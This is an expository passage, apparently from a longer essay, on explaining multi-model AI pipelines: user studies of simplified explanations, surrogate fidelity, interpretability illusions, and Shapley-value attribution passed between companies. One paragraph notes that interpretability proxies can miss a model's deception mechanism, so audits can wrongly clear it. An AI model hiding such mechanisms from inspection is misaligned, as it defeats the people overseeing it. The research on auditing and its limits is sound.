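The two groups with full accounts differed only in the song sheet, so comparing them isolates the effect of simplifying the trees. The real trees led to better average understanding and more trust, while the one-feature sheet gave people a better grasp of how the system chose artists and a higher opinion of the explanations' value. This comparison involves eight people, and it tests a far more drastic simplification than a single tree with several tests.

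The two groups that saw real trees differed only in how fully everything else was explained. The group with the fuller explanation ranked at the top, and the other ranked near the bottom. The flowchart may be part of the reason, since half of the people who consulted it described the recommendation process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet. This is probably the study's most useful hint for someone explaining a pipeline, because the flowchart showed how the stages fitted together. But the group without it also saw fewer listeners and no certainty score, so the flowchart's own effect remains unknown.

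Kulesza and colleagues suggest that the complicated tree sheets drew attention away from the flowchart. They report that people who saw real trees looked at the flowchart 0.8 times on average, compared with 1.4 times for the one-feature group. However, half of the people who saw real trees never received the flowchart. If the average includes them, the other half looked at it about 1.6 times each, more than the one-feature group.

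The scoring is also a problem because the researchers counted it as an error to say that the computer's reasoning followed "a single path through a decision tree", which is what the single-tree sheet showed. A participant in that group who correctly said that loudness mattered, and added that the song passed one list of tests, would gain a point for the feature and lose one for the process. If she had mentioned only loudness, she would have kept her point.

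This scoring is a fair measure of what people know about the real system, because a false belief is still false when it comes from an official explanation. But it is a poor test of whether the simplified sheet was confusing, since a person could understand the sheet perfectly and lose points for repeating it. Readers could still earn credit by saying that a combination of features had led to the choice. The single-tree sheet supported that answer, but the one-feature sheet did not, so its readers had to get the idea elsewhere.

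The scoring may also have favoured longer explanations, because people who had read about more parts of the system had more opportunities to say something correct. The researchers did not ask participants to predict which songs the system would recommend, a task that a single tree might have helped them do well.

Finally, the sample was tiny. Even if the explanations had made no difference, one of the four groups would have taken at least three of the top four places about 12 percent of the time. Kulesza and colleagues call their study qualitative and report no significance tests. It is good evidence that simplified explanations can leave people with false beliefs and cause distrust, but we can't use it to estimate how often this happens or how large the effect is.

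### Better understanding and better results

Two years later, *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) turned these findings into advice for designers. Two of its principles are that an explanation should not describe a model as less complex than it is and should not overwhelm people. If a model would be too hard to explain truthfully, the paper suggests choosing a simpler one.

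The researchers tested this approach with a program that sorted messages about hockey and baseball into folders. Its single model based predictions on how often each word appeared in each folder and how many messages each folder held. Forty people used a version that showed the words and folder sizes behind each prediction, and let them add, remove or adjust the importance of words. Another 37 used a version without these features and could correct the program only by filing messages themselves. Both groups started with ten filed messages and had 30 minutes to make the program as accurate as possible.

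The group that saw explanations scored 15.8 out of 24 on a test of how the model worked, and the other group scored 10.4. Most of the gap came from questions about words that affected the predictions despite having no obvious link to a topic. The group with explanations averaged 6.8 out of 8 on these questions, and the other group averaged 2.8. People learned much less from the explanations about folder size, where even the group that saw them averaged only 1.8 out of 8.

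The test used new messages about swimming and tennis, but it was not quite equal because the researchers gave the explanation group a sheet of the words that mattered. Some of that group's advantage may therefore come from having the sheet during the test, although they still needed some understanding of it to use it properly.

Which group performed better depended on which words the program used. The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrongly filed messages and missed ones. With the limited set of words that the program used during the experiment, the explanation group scored 0.85 and the other group 0.77. The researchers then retrained the model on every word in the messages that participants had filed. The group without explanations now did better, scoring 0.94 against 0.87, because its members had filed 182 messages on average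 and the explanation group only 47.

Across all 77 participants, better understanding correlated only weakly with better results (0.28). A person who knows little about a model can still improve it a great deal by supplying enough examples.

This experiment is often more useful than the 2013 one for judging whether explanations help, because it is larger and the grader of the understanding test did not know which version each participant had used. It provides little evidence about simplification, because neither group received an explanation that misdescribed the model. The group with explanations also received extra controls, so the benefits could have come from the explanations or the controls.

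### The illusion of understanding

People often believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it for devices such as crossbows and natural phenomena such as tides. They suggested that it happens partly because people who can name the parts of something tend to assume they know how the whole works. If so, telling a loan applicant that the system contains a bureau's model and a bank's model could create as much false confidence as telling her that it is one model.

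Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for this illusion in people reading explanations of loan predictions. The model, again an ensemble of 100 decision trees, estimated the risk that a borrower would miss a payment. The explanation started from the average risk of 32 percent and showed how much each fact about the borrower raised or lowered it, without showing the trees. For one borrower, having three or more dependants lowered the estimate by 7 percentage points.

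Such a sum exactly matches the model's output for that borrower. But the trees use facts in combination, so the same fact can have a different effect for another borrower. Participants knew about these combinations but still misjudged them. For example, one participant formed the rule that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk, which overlooked the effect of another fact.

Forty people took part with a moderator on a video call, and 107 took part online without one. They rated their own understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages.

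| Stage | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering eight questions about its predictions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On average, the moderated group answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly, and the online group 2.66. Guessing would have produced 1.86, so people learned only enough to answer about one more question correctly. The online group was less confident afterward than before seeing any explanation.

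Writing an explanation made many moderated participants lose confidence, but most online participants lost it only when they saw their scores, perhaps because they had put in less effort. The online group spent an average of 3.8 minutes exploring the explanations, while the moderated group spent 9.8.

This makes it risky to judge an explanation by asking readers whether they understood it. A survey that stopped after the exploration stage would have recorded an improvement in the online group and missed the later fall. However, the experiment does not show that simplification caused the overconfidence, because no group saw the real trees or any other kind of explanation. The online participants also rated their understanding above the middle of the scale when they had seen only predictions, and some of the later increase may have come from spending more time with the model.

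### When explanations replace investigation

Professionals can have these problems too. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) asked 119 people with machine-learning experience five multiple-choice questions about a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. One group had ordinary programming tools, two had charts explaining the model, and two had interactive dashboards.

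The group without explanation tools answered 59 percent of the questions correctly, while the other four groups answered 41 to 44 percent correctly. It spent about 20 minutes on the questions, and the others spent three to five. Its members rated their confidence lower, despite doing better. The dashboards did not encourage the more careful thought that the researchers had hoped for. They took more mental effort than the charts and produced no better answers.

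Kaur and colleagues explain this through bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and information settle for an answer that seems good enough. A clear chart makes it easy to find such an answer, whether or not the answer is right.

Two details of the experiment weaken its evidence against explanations. For each question, the researchers included a wrong answer designed to look right to someone reading the charts. The group without explanation tools could also open hints, at least one of which contained the same kind of chart that other groups saw from the start. That group opened about three of its five hints on average, so the experiment partly compares people who looked for an explanation with people who received one immediately.

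The study also offers a rough check on whether simplification caused the errors. In one of the chart groups, the model added up a separate effect for each feature, and the charts showed those effects directly. In the other, the model combined many decision trees, and the charts summarised its behaviour as contributions from each feature. If simplification had caused most of the errors, the first group should have done much better, but it scored 44 percent and the second scored 42 percent. This is weak evidence because the groups had different models as well as different explanations, but it suggests that people can misread an exact explanation about as easily as a simplified one.

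### Giving people more detail

Revealing detail gradually may help if short explanations mislead people and long ones exhaust them. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* reports an experiment comparing summaries with detailed explanations that people either saw all at once or opened in stages. People who opened the detail in stages took in much more content than people who read summaries, and reported similar mental effort. People who saw all the detail at once did not consistently produce better critiques than people who read summaries. Participants still preferred summaries because they felt comfortable with them.

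That experiment concerned the data behind a model, and its findings may not apply to explanations of how several models work together. They do fit a 2013 suggestion by Kulesza and colleagues that people could start with a concrete explanation of one result and open a more abstract account of the system when they wanted it. A lender could first show an applicant the reason for her refusal, then let her open a second layer showing that the bureau had used her payment record and passed its output to the bank.

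### A direct comparison

None of these experiments gave one group a one-model explanation of a pipeline and another a truthful account of its components, with everything else the same. The lending system would suit such a test. One group would read the sentence about the three conditions for approval. A second would read the bureau's rule, the bank's rule and a statement of what passes between them. A third would read the same sentence as the first group and also learn that a bureau and a bank each have a model, but not how the models connect.

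The researchers would then ask everyone to predict decisions for several applicants, to say who could correct a mistaken payment record, and to predict what would happen if the bureau stopped considering credit history. Readers of the one-model sentence might do best at predicting decisions, because it contains everything they need for that task and they have less to remember. They could only guess at the other two answers. The third group would show whether naming the components increases people's confidence without improving their answers.

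Participants should rate their understanding before and after the questions, and separately rate how much they trust the explanation. The researchers should also check whether people remember what they read, to distinguish those who faithfully repeat a simplified explanation from those who failed to follow it. They would need about 64 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups. The music study had four or five in each group.

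## A simple model trained to copy the whole system

Engineers can build a surrogate, like the single tree in the music study, for any system they can run, no matter how many components it has or who owns them. They need only the system's inputs and outputs.

### Building a surrogate

Suppose an engineer wants a surrogate of the lending system.

1. She collects sample inputs, such as the facts about 10,000 past applicants.
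2. She runs each applicant through the whole system and records the decision. Whether the applicant later repaid a loan is irrelevant, because the surrogate has to copy the system's decisions, right or wrong.
3. She trains a simple model, such as a small decision tree, on most of these pairs of inputs and decisions.
4. She tests the tree on the pairs she held back. A tree can memorise the examples it was trained on, so its agreement with the system on those would look better than it is.

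The result of the last step is an estimate of output fidelity. If M is the system, S the surrogate and D the distribution that supplies the inputs, then

F(S, M, D) = probability that S(x) = M(x), when x is drawn from D.

With n test inputs, the estimate is the number of agreements divided by n.

This measure needs adjusting when the system's outputs are random or numerical. If a system approves a borderline applicant on 70 percent of runs, a perfect copy that makes its own random choices will agree with it on only 58 percent of runs (0.7² + 0.3²). The engineer should instead compare how often the surrogate and the system give each output. If the output is a number, such as a price, exact agreement is too strict. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) uses R² instead, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared difference between the surrogate's and the system's outputs to the variance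 of the system's outputs. A perfect copy scores 1, and always guessing the system's average output scores 0.

A surrogate can copy a model closely and still predict actual outcomes much less accurately than the model does. Eshbaugh trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate matched the network's predictions with an R² of 0.92, but its R² against the actual costs was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the costs.

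### How a change in the inputs changes fidelity

Suppose a router sends 95 percent of cases to model A and 5 percent to model B. A surrogate of the whole system copies A perfectly and matches B on 40 percent of B's cases. Its fidelity is the average over the two routes, weighted by their shares:

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.97.

Now suppose users start bringing more of the cases that go to B, and B's share rises to 40 percent:

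0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.4 = 0.76.

The router, both models and the surrogate are unchanged. Even 0.76 may be too high, because it is correct only if the surrogate still matches B on 40 percent of B's cases, and the new cases may be of a different kind.

A surrogate can also score high while containing nothing about B. If A and B would give the same answer on 40 percent of B's cases, a copy of A scores 0.97 too. An engineer can check for this by running A alone on B's cases and comparing the result with the surrogate's.

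It is therefore better to report fidelity for each route, along with the route's current share of cases. If the shares change, readers can recalculate the average from figures such as "100 percent on A's cases, 40 percent on B's." A precise estimate for B requires sampling extra cases from that route, because a random test set of 1,000 would include only about 50. The margin of error on the 40 percent figure would then be about 14 percentage points either way, compared with about 4 points if the test set included 500 of B's cases.

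Pipelines need a separate figure for each component, because a later component can hide errors in the copy of an earlier one. Suppose someone simplifies the bureau's rule to "output 1 if there are no missed payments", dropping credit history, and describes the bank's rule correctly. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the simplified bureau agrees with the real one on 75 percent of them. The simplified pipeline agrees with the real pipeline on 87.5 percent, because the bank refuses applicants with insufficient income whatever the bureau outputs. If every applicant had sufficient income, the bank's model would hide none of the bureau errors, and the pipeline's figure would also be 75 percent.

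### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Eshbaugh also trained a network to predict Californian house prices using only homes in the middle 80 percent by income, trained a linear surrogate to copy it, and tested both on homes outside that range. The R² between their predictions was about 0.65 within the training range but 0.289 for homes in the lowest 10 percent by income. Part of this drop may be due to how R² is calculated, since it falls when the network's predictions vary less, even if the surrogate's errors are no larger. For homes in the highest 10 percent, R² stayed at about 0.65 although the network's typical error on real prices rose from 0.519 to 0.927, so the surrogate's fidelity did not reveal the network's loss of accuracy.

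The most detailed experiments on this problem concern Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. A Transformer contains attention heads, which determine which earlier parts of a text the network uses at each point. A head compares a list of numbers for the current position, called the query, with a list for each earlier position, called the key. Researchers often simplify queries and keys to see what a head is doing. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) put the simplified heads back into the running network and checked whether its predictions stayed the same.

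Their main task was matching brackets. They trained small two-layer Transformers on 200,000 sequences containing 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and tested whether the networks could choose the right closing bracket when its partner was at least ten positions back. They simplified the second layer's attention in three ways:

- **Fewer dimensions:** keep only the directions in which the queries and keys vary most, found by a method called singular value decomposition.
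- **Clustering:** replace each query or key with the centre of the nearest group of similar ones.
- **One-hot attention:** make the head attend only to its highest-scoring position.

The first two depend on data, and the researchers fitted them to 1,000 training sequences.

With only four of the original 32 dimensions, the simplified network agreed with the original on nearly 100 percent of predictions for sequences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. The simplified queries and keys seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, which was enough for the familiar patterns, but lost finer differences between depths.

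One-hot attention failed in the opposite direction. The simplified version matched the original well on new patterns but not on sequences nested more deeply than any in training, where it was slightly more accurate than the original's roughly 75 percent. A simplification that outperforms the original is still unfaithful, and anyone who used it to predict the original's mistakes would miss some of them.

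Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger networks trained only on Java code to predict the next character. Simplifying one head at a time preserved more predictions on new Java code than on code in JavaScript, PHP or Go. The worst case was a head that helps the network repeat a word from earlier in the code. With that head cut to 16 of its 64 dimensions, the network kept 75 percent of its correct predictions for repeated words in Java, and as few as 61 percent in the other languages.

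There was no gap on Java code nested more deeply than the training examples, perhaps because real code offers other clues to which bracket comes next. In another task, which was to translate instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, simplification caused no visible gap when the instructions used a familiar verb in new combinations, and only a small one when the outputs were longer than in training. It is hard to predict which kinds of unfamiliar input will produce a gap.

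These experiments simplified parts of single, small networks, one part at a time, so the percentages are weak evidence about a pipeline of separately trained models. But the reason for the gap applies to pipelines too, since an engineer who fits a simple copy to sampled inputs has no evidence about how it behaves on other kinds of input. In a pipeline, retraining one model can also give another model unfamiliar inputs. When the bureau retrains its model, the bank's model starts receiving a different mix of scores, even if the same people apply for loans. Engineers who tested a copy of the bank's model on the old mix then need to test it again.

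Adding unusual cases to the sample should help, though Friedman and colleagues doubt that it always would. A simplification usually keeps whatever varies most, so it can still discard a weak signal that matters in rare cases.

### High fidelity with the wrong features

A surrogate can agree with a system on every input and still use different features. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with an example in which two features always have equal values. The system outputs 1 when the second feature is zero or more. A surrogate that applies the same rule to the first feature has perfect fidelity, but it explains the outputs with a feature the system never uses.

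The same could happen with the lending system. If everyone in the engineer's sample who has no missed payments also has a long credit history, the rule "approve if there are no missed payments and income is sufficient" matches every decision. The engineer would discover the missing condition only when the system refused someone with a short, clean record.

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested how such explanations affect trust. They used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States, and asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict who would flee or reoffend. The students most often objected to race and gender, and most wanted the model to include previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted. They also built three explanations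 of it, all with high fidelity.

Forty-one of the students each saw either the model or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with both kinds of fact | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
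| Explanation with neither | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with the wanted facts only | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

The explanation with the highest fidelity led to almost the least trust, and fidelity differences of a point or two can hardly explain a 78-point gap in trust. The students' written reasons were also mostly about whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. They trusted the model when the explanation hid these features, even though the researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

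Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are uncertain. The study measured the students' trust but didn't test whether they knew which features the model used. The researchers also designed the explanations to mislead, so the results don't show how often an honest engineer would produce one like them. This could happen by accident, because training a surrogate for fidelity doesn't favor the system's own features over others that predict the same outputs. Rudin criticized explanations of COMPAS for the reverse mistake of citing race when the original model may not use it.

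Letting people ask directly about the features that worry them may help. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six other students a tool that could show how the model treated defendants of different races and genders, and only one trusted the model, though six people are too few to settle the matter.

### Proxy models of a network's internal workings

Some researchers try to avoid these problems by copying what happens inside a network as well as its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and calls the simpler copies proxy models. A common kind is the sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds the numbers at one layer of a network, called activations, from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few at a time. Researchers then try to work out what each pattern represents.

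Barez and colleagues consider the fidelity of proxy models an open problem. A proxy that matches the original's outputs may contain patterns and mechanisms that the original lacks. A sparse autoencoder can even reconstruct a network's activations accurately without computing them the way the network does. A proxy may also lack mechanisms that the original has, which is more worrying for safety. The original may have a mechanism for deception even if researchers find none in the proxy.

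The review therefore recommends stating how much of a model the researchers examined. Its example is "no deception circuit was found within nodes and edges with top-10% attribution scores", a much weaker claim than "no deception circuit exists". It also warns that these tools can fail without visible errors when inputs change, and advises developers to keep checking them on live data. Anyone who relies on a surrogate of a deployed system could likewise regularly compare its outputs with the system's on recent cases, checking each route separately.

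*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a geometric account of how proxies fail on new inputs. Activations are lists of numbers, so we can picture them as arrows. On any one kind of input, most of the arrows' length lies along a limited set of directions. A dictionary trained on those inputs covers those directions, but a different kind of input, such as text in another language, can use different ones. In the simplest case, there is one direction and the new inputs turn it by 30 degrees, so the old dictionary captures only 75 percent of the arrows' squared length.

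Lim and colleagues prove lower and upper limits on this extra loss, each proportional to the square of the distance between the old and new directions, so any misalignment adds some loss. To correct for this, they rotate the dictionary towards the new directions and then refit it on unlabelled examples of the new inputs. They report that this does at least as well as retraining the proxy on the new data in tests of whether its patterns affect the network's outputs. The same patterns still switch on for the same inputs after the adjustment, but their meaning and effects may have changed, so researchers may need to check the old labels.

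Better copies of a network's internal workings would not show how several networks pass results to one another. Barez and colleagues suggest that interventions could show whether a proxy and the original share a mechanism. Interventions can test explanations of pipelines in the same way.

### Whether a short explanation can be completely faithful

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* proves that no explanation can be both interpretable and completely faithful if the task is complex and the system performs it well. Surrogates may therefore fall short even if methods improve.

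The proof needs a measurable version of each condition. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed computer program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output, as precisely as anyone wants. To be interpretable an explanation must at least be short, so the proof concerns length. The complexity of a task is the length of the shortest program that produces the right output from the input, known as Kolmogorov complexity. Performance depends on the probability Q that the system gives to the right output, and the measure is −log₂ Q, which is 0 when the system is certain of the right output and grows as Q falls. Apart from a constant and a small correction, the result for a single input is

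−log₂ Q + length of the explanation ≥ complexity of the right output,

with everything measured in bits.

File compression gives an idea of why this is true. Someone with a completely faithful explanation can calculate the probability of every output, and so can encode the right one in about −log₂ Q bits. The explanation and the code together are enough to produce that output, so their combined length can't be much less than the length of the shortest program that produces it. If the right output has a complexity of 10,000 bits and −log₂ Q is 2,000, the explanation needs at least about 8,000 bits, or a little over 1,100 characters of plain text.

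Some systems have short, completely faithful explanations. One that outputs 10,000 fair coin tosses has a complex output and a one-line explanation, but nobody can predict the tosses, so it fails on performance. The lending system has a short explanation because its task is simple. A language model's parameters and the code that runs it are a completely faithful explanation, but one too long for anyone to read. According to the paper, a small model with seven billion parameters takes up 28 billion bits even when compressed, and a person reading day and night would get through about four billion bits a year.

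The theorem covers systems with any number of components because it concerns only the relation between inputs and outputs. However, it is a weak constraint when outputs are short. A program can always produce an output by containing it, so the complexity of an output is never much greater than its length. For a single decision to approve or refuse a loan, the inequality requires almost nothing. It becomes a strong constraint when outputs are long, as with images, or when we treat thousands of decisions as one output. Nobody can calculate the complexity of a realistic task, and the paper acknowledges that this part of its argument is a hypothesis, supported by the poor performance of text generators before large language models.

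The theorem applies only to complete faithfulness, so it doesn't rule out partial explanations. The paper recommends these and concludes that rules for AI should assume that explanations will always be incomplete. It also allows for replacing the system with a simple surrogate. An institution that does this has a completely faithful explanation of its decisions but loses some performance.

The theorem does not set a minimum length for an imperfect explanation, such as one that is right 97 percent of the time, and the paper leaves that question to future work. The theorem also does not rule out explanations that are exact over a limited range. If A follows a simple rule, the operator of the routed system could publish that rule for A's 95 percent of cases, explain how to tell which cases go to A, and acknowledge that they have no short explanation of B.

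## Explaining one output through a chain of models

A bank that explains a loan decision using only its own model can trace the decision back only as far as the credit score. Suppose an applicant meets all three conditions for approval (h = 1, p = 1, i = 1), and the bank compares her with a baseline applicant who meets none of them (0, 0, 0). The bank's model approves the first and refuses the second. Approval requires both the bureau's credit score and the income to be 1, so an even split attributes half of the difference between the two decisions to each.

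Telling an applicant that her credit score counted for half of a lending decision tells her little about her own circumstances. Chen and colleagues had the same problem with the data for their lending experiment, which included a risk estimate from an outside source. They removed the estimate because it was opaque. Their method traces an explanation back through a score to the facts the score is based on.

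### The Shapley value

The method divides credit among inputs that work together by building on the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide the results of a joint effort among the participants. For an AI system, the calculation starts with the baseline applicant, changes one input at a time to the real applicant's value, and credits each input with the resulting change in output. That credit depends on the order of the changes, so an input's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order.

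For input j out of n inputs, the Shapley value is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others have the baseline's. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S change before j.

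The lending system has three input facts, which can be changed in six orders. Its output stays at 0 until all three have changed, so the last fact to change gets all the credit. Each fact comes last in two of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3.

These shares add up to 1, the difference between approval and refusal. They always add up in this way, because in every order the steps lead from the baseline output to the applicant's output. This property is known as efficiency. If f is the system, x the applicant and x′ the baseline, then

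φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(x′).

Shapley's rule is the only one with efficiency and a few other attractive properties, such as giving nothing to a participant who never makes a difference. But Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that researchers define v in several ways and get very different shares. A common alternative defines v(S) as the average output for people in the data who match the applicant on the inputs in S. An input that the model ignores can then get credit because it is correlated with one that the model uses. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a model of diabetes that ignored seven of its ten inputs, and this definition of v gave all seven a non-zero share.

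Chen and colleagues use baselines, partly because the resulting shares better identify the inputs a model uses. Baselines also suit a pipeline with several owners, because the alternative would need data on how the bureau's facts and the bank's facts vary together, and perhaps neither company holds both.

### Passing shares back through the models

Chen and colleagues call their method G-DeepSHAP, short for Generalized DeepSHAP. At its centre is the generalised rescale rule, which works backwards from the last model:

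1. Run the applicant and the baseline through the whole pipeline, and record what each model outputs for both.
2. Divide the change in the last model's output among that model's own inputs.
3. If one of those inputs is another model's output, divide its share by the amount that it changed from the baseline. The result is a share per unit of change.
4. Divide the change in the earlier model's output among its inputs, and multiply each result by the share per unit. Repeat until only original inputs remain.

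Write s for the bureau's output for the applicant and s′ for its output for the baseline. A fact that the bureau uses then gets

share of the fact = (the fact's part of the change in s) × (share of s in the bank's decision) ÷ (s − s′).

*Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019) derives this rule from a chain in which every model is a weighted sum. Suppose a bureau adds 2 points to a credit score for each year of credit history, and a bank's output rises by 0.1 for each point. Five extra years then contribute 5 × 2 × 0.1 = 1 to the bank's output. If two applicants' scores differ by 30 points, including the 10 from those five years, the score contributes 30 × 0.1 = 3. Dividing 3 by 30 recovers the effect per point, 0.1, and multiplying that by 10 points gives 1 again. For weighted sums, the rule therefore gives exactly the Shapley value of the whole chain.

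For other models, the division gives an average effect per point between the baseline and the applicant, so the result is an approximation. The rule extends the one that DeepLIFT, an earlier method, applies between the layers of a neural network. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that DeepLIFT's rule amounts to the chain rule of calculus with average slopes in place of derivatives. Chen and colleagues' extension allows a different attribution method for each component, such as an exact one for decision trees, as long as each method's shares add up to the change in its component's output.

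In the lending example, the bureau's output and income each have a 1/2 share in the bank's model. The bureau's output changed by 1, so its share per unit is also 1/2. That change required both history and payments, so each accounts for half of it. History and payments therefore have shares of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 each, and income keeps its 1/2.

The total is still 1. The bureau's shares add up to the change in its output, so after the division and multiplication they add up to the share the bank assigned to the score. But a correct total is only weak evidence that the individual shares are right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that three well-known methods for neural networks, including DeepLIFT, all preserve the total but distribute it differently.

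### What the companies exchange

Each company can do its own part of this calculation without revealing its model. The bank explains its decision in terms of its own data and the scores it bought, then sends each score's share to the company that produced it. That company divides the share among its own inputs and sends the results back. The bank can then explain the decision to the applicant in terms of her history, payments and income.

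This works only if the companies use the same baselines. Suppose an applicant's score is 700. The bank compares her with someone who scored 500 and finds that the 200-point difference raised her chance of approval by 0.4. The bureau compares her with someone who scored 600, then divides the 0.4 among facts that account for a difference of only 100 points. The shares mix two different comparisons, but they still add up to 0.4, so checking the total would not reveal the error. To prevent this, the companies have to agree on specific baseline applicants. The bureau needs those applicants' credit records, and the bank needs their incomes and has to use the scores that the bureau's model gives them.

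In practice the companies need many baselines. With only one, any input on which the applicant and the baseline agree gets no credit, however much the model relies on it. Chen and colleagues show this with photographs of black objects, including a horse and an ostrich. The black pixels got almost no credit when the baseline was an all-black image, but a large share when the baselines were 1,000 random photographs. The companies should run the calculation separately for each baseline and then average the shares, because comparing the applicant with the average baseline gives a different answer unless the models are weighted sums.

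The exchange reveals some private information. The bureau learns how strongly its score affected the bank's decision, and the bank learns which facts mattered to the bureau's model. The exchange also relies on honesty, because a company could hide its use of a fact by moving that fact's share to another fact, and the bank could not tell from the total.

### When the shares come out wrong

Chen and colleagues describe G-DeepSHAP as a biased estimate of the Shapley value, and accept the bias in return for speed. The errors can matter to applicants. Suppose the bureau gives 40 points for a long history and 20 points for no missed payments, and the bank approves anyone with sufficient income and at least 40 points. An applicant has 60 points, the baseline applicant has none, and both have the same sufficient income. The bank attributes the approval entirely to the score. The bureau then divides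 that credit in proportion to points, so history gets 2/3 and payments get 1/3.

But the payment record can never change this bank's decision. Anyone with a long history has enough points without it, and nobody with a short history can reach 40. Shapley values computed for the whole system correctly give history 1 and payments 0. Although each company has explained its own model accurately, the combined explanation gives a third of the credit to the payment record.

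The rule can also assign zero to facts that affect the decision. Suppose the bureau starts everyone at 600, adds 40 points for a long history and subtracts 40 for a missed payment, and the bank requires 620. An applicant with a long history and a missed payment scores 600, the same as a baseline applicant with neither, so the rule gives both facts a share of zero. Yet without the missed payment, the applicant would have scored 640 and got the loan. Shapley values computed on the whole system are +1/2 for the history and −1/2 for the missed payment.

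RevealCancel, a more elaborate rule also from DeepLIFT, separates the inputs that raise a score from those that lower it, and would give the correct shares here. On a small artificial function in the 2019 paper, an improved version came much closer to the Shapley value than the rescale rule did. But the bank would have to run its model on two more scores, 640 and 560, so the companies would need to exchange more information.

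Ensembles that average or add up their components' outputs don't have this problem. The Shapley value of an average is the average of the components' Shapley values, so each component can be explained separately without losing accuracy. An ensemble that takes a majority vote does have the problem, because the vote works like the bank's cut-off.

### Do the boundaries between components matter?

Even without these errors, the shares depend on which component combines which facts. In the alternative system described earlier, a payments company's model combines the payment record with income, and the bank's model then adds credit history. This system makes the same decision as the original for every applicant, but the shares are different.

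| Method | History | Payments | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing shares back, bureau combines history and payments | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Passing shares back, payments company combines payments and income | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Shapley value of the whole system, either arrangement | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue that attributions should have implementation invariance, meaning that two systems with the same output for every input always get the same attributions. They would call it a defect if a method gave two such systems different attributions. On their view, an attribution assigns credit for an output to the inputs, so how the system computes the output should not affect it. They also note that training from different starting points can produce different parameter values for the same function, and that explanations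 should not vary because of this.

They trace the failure to the use of average slopes, which do not generally obey the chain rule. Average slopes do obey it in a chain with one number at each stage, because the intermediate changes cancel. They may not when a model combines several inputs, as both lending models do.

An extreme case comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, another method that passes credit backwards through a neural network. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) starts with a network whose output ignores parts of the image. It then adds internal connections from those parts, with effects that cancel exactly, so the outputs stay the same. After this change, one version of the method, which counts only positive contributions, moved nearly all the credit to the ignored parts.

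A lender could also exploit this dependence on boundaries to make an embarrassing fact look unimportant, by moving it into a component with many others. If the bureau's model required ten facts instead of two, each would get a share of 1/20 and income would still get 1/2, although all eleven would be equally necessary.

The objection is weaker for separately trained models than for the layers of one network. The boundary between the bureau and the bank determines who holds the payment record and whose retraining could change the result, and it is not an accident of training. It is reasonable to ask how to divide credit first among the things the bank considered and then among the facts behind each, and the answer is 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

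Implementation invariance doesn't determine a single correct answer either. Sundararajan and colleagues' method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the output's sensitivity to each input along a straight line from the baseline to the case. Like the Shapley value, it doesn't depend on how a system is built. But if the output is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the case is (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers seems somewhat subjective.

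In 1977, Guillermo Owen proposed a version of the game-theoretic Shapley value for participants who belong to groups. It averages only over orders in which the members of each group change one after another. If history and payments form a group, four orders remain: h, p, i; p, h, i; i, h, p; and i, p, h. Income comes last in two of them, and history and payments each come last in one. The Owen value is therefore 1/4 for history, 1/4 for payments and 1/2 for income, the same as when the companies pass shares back.

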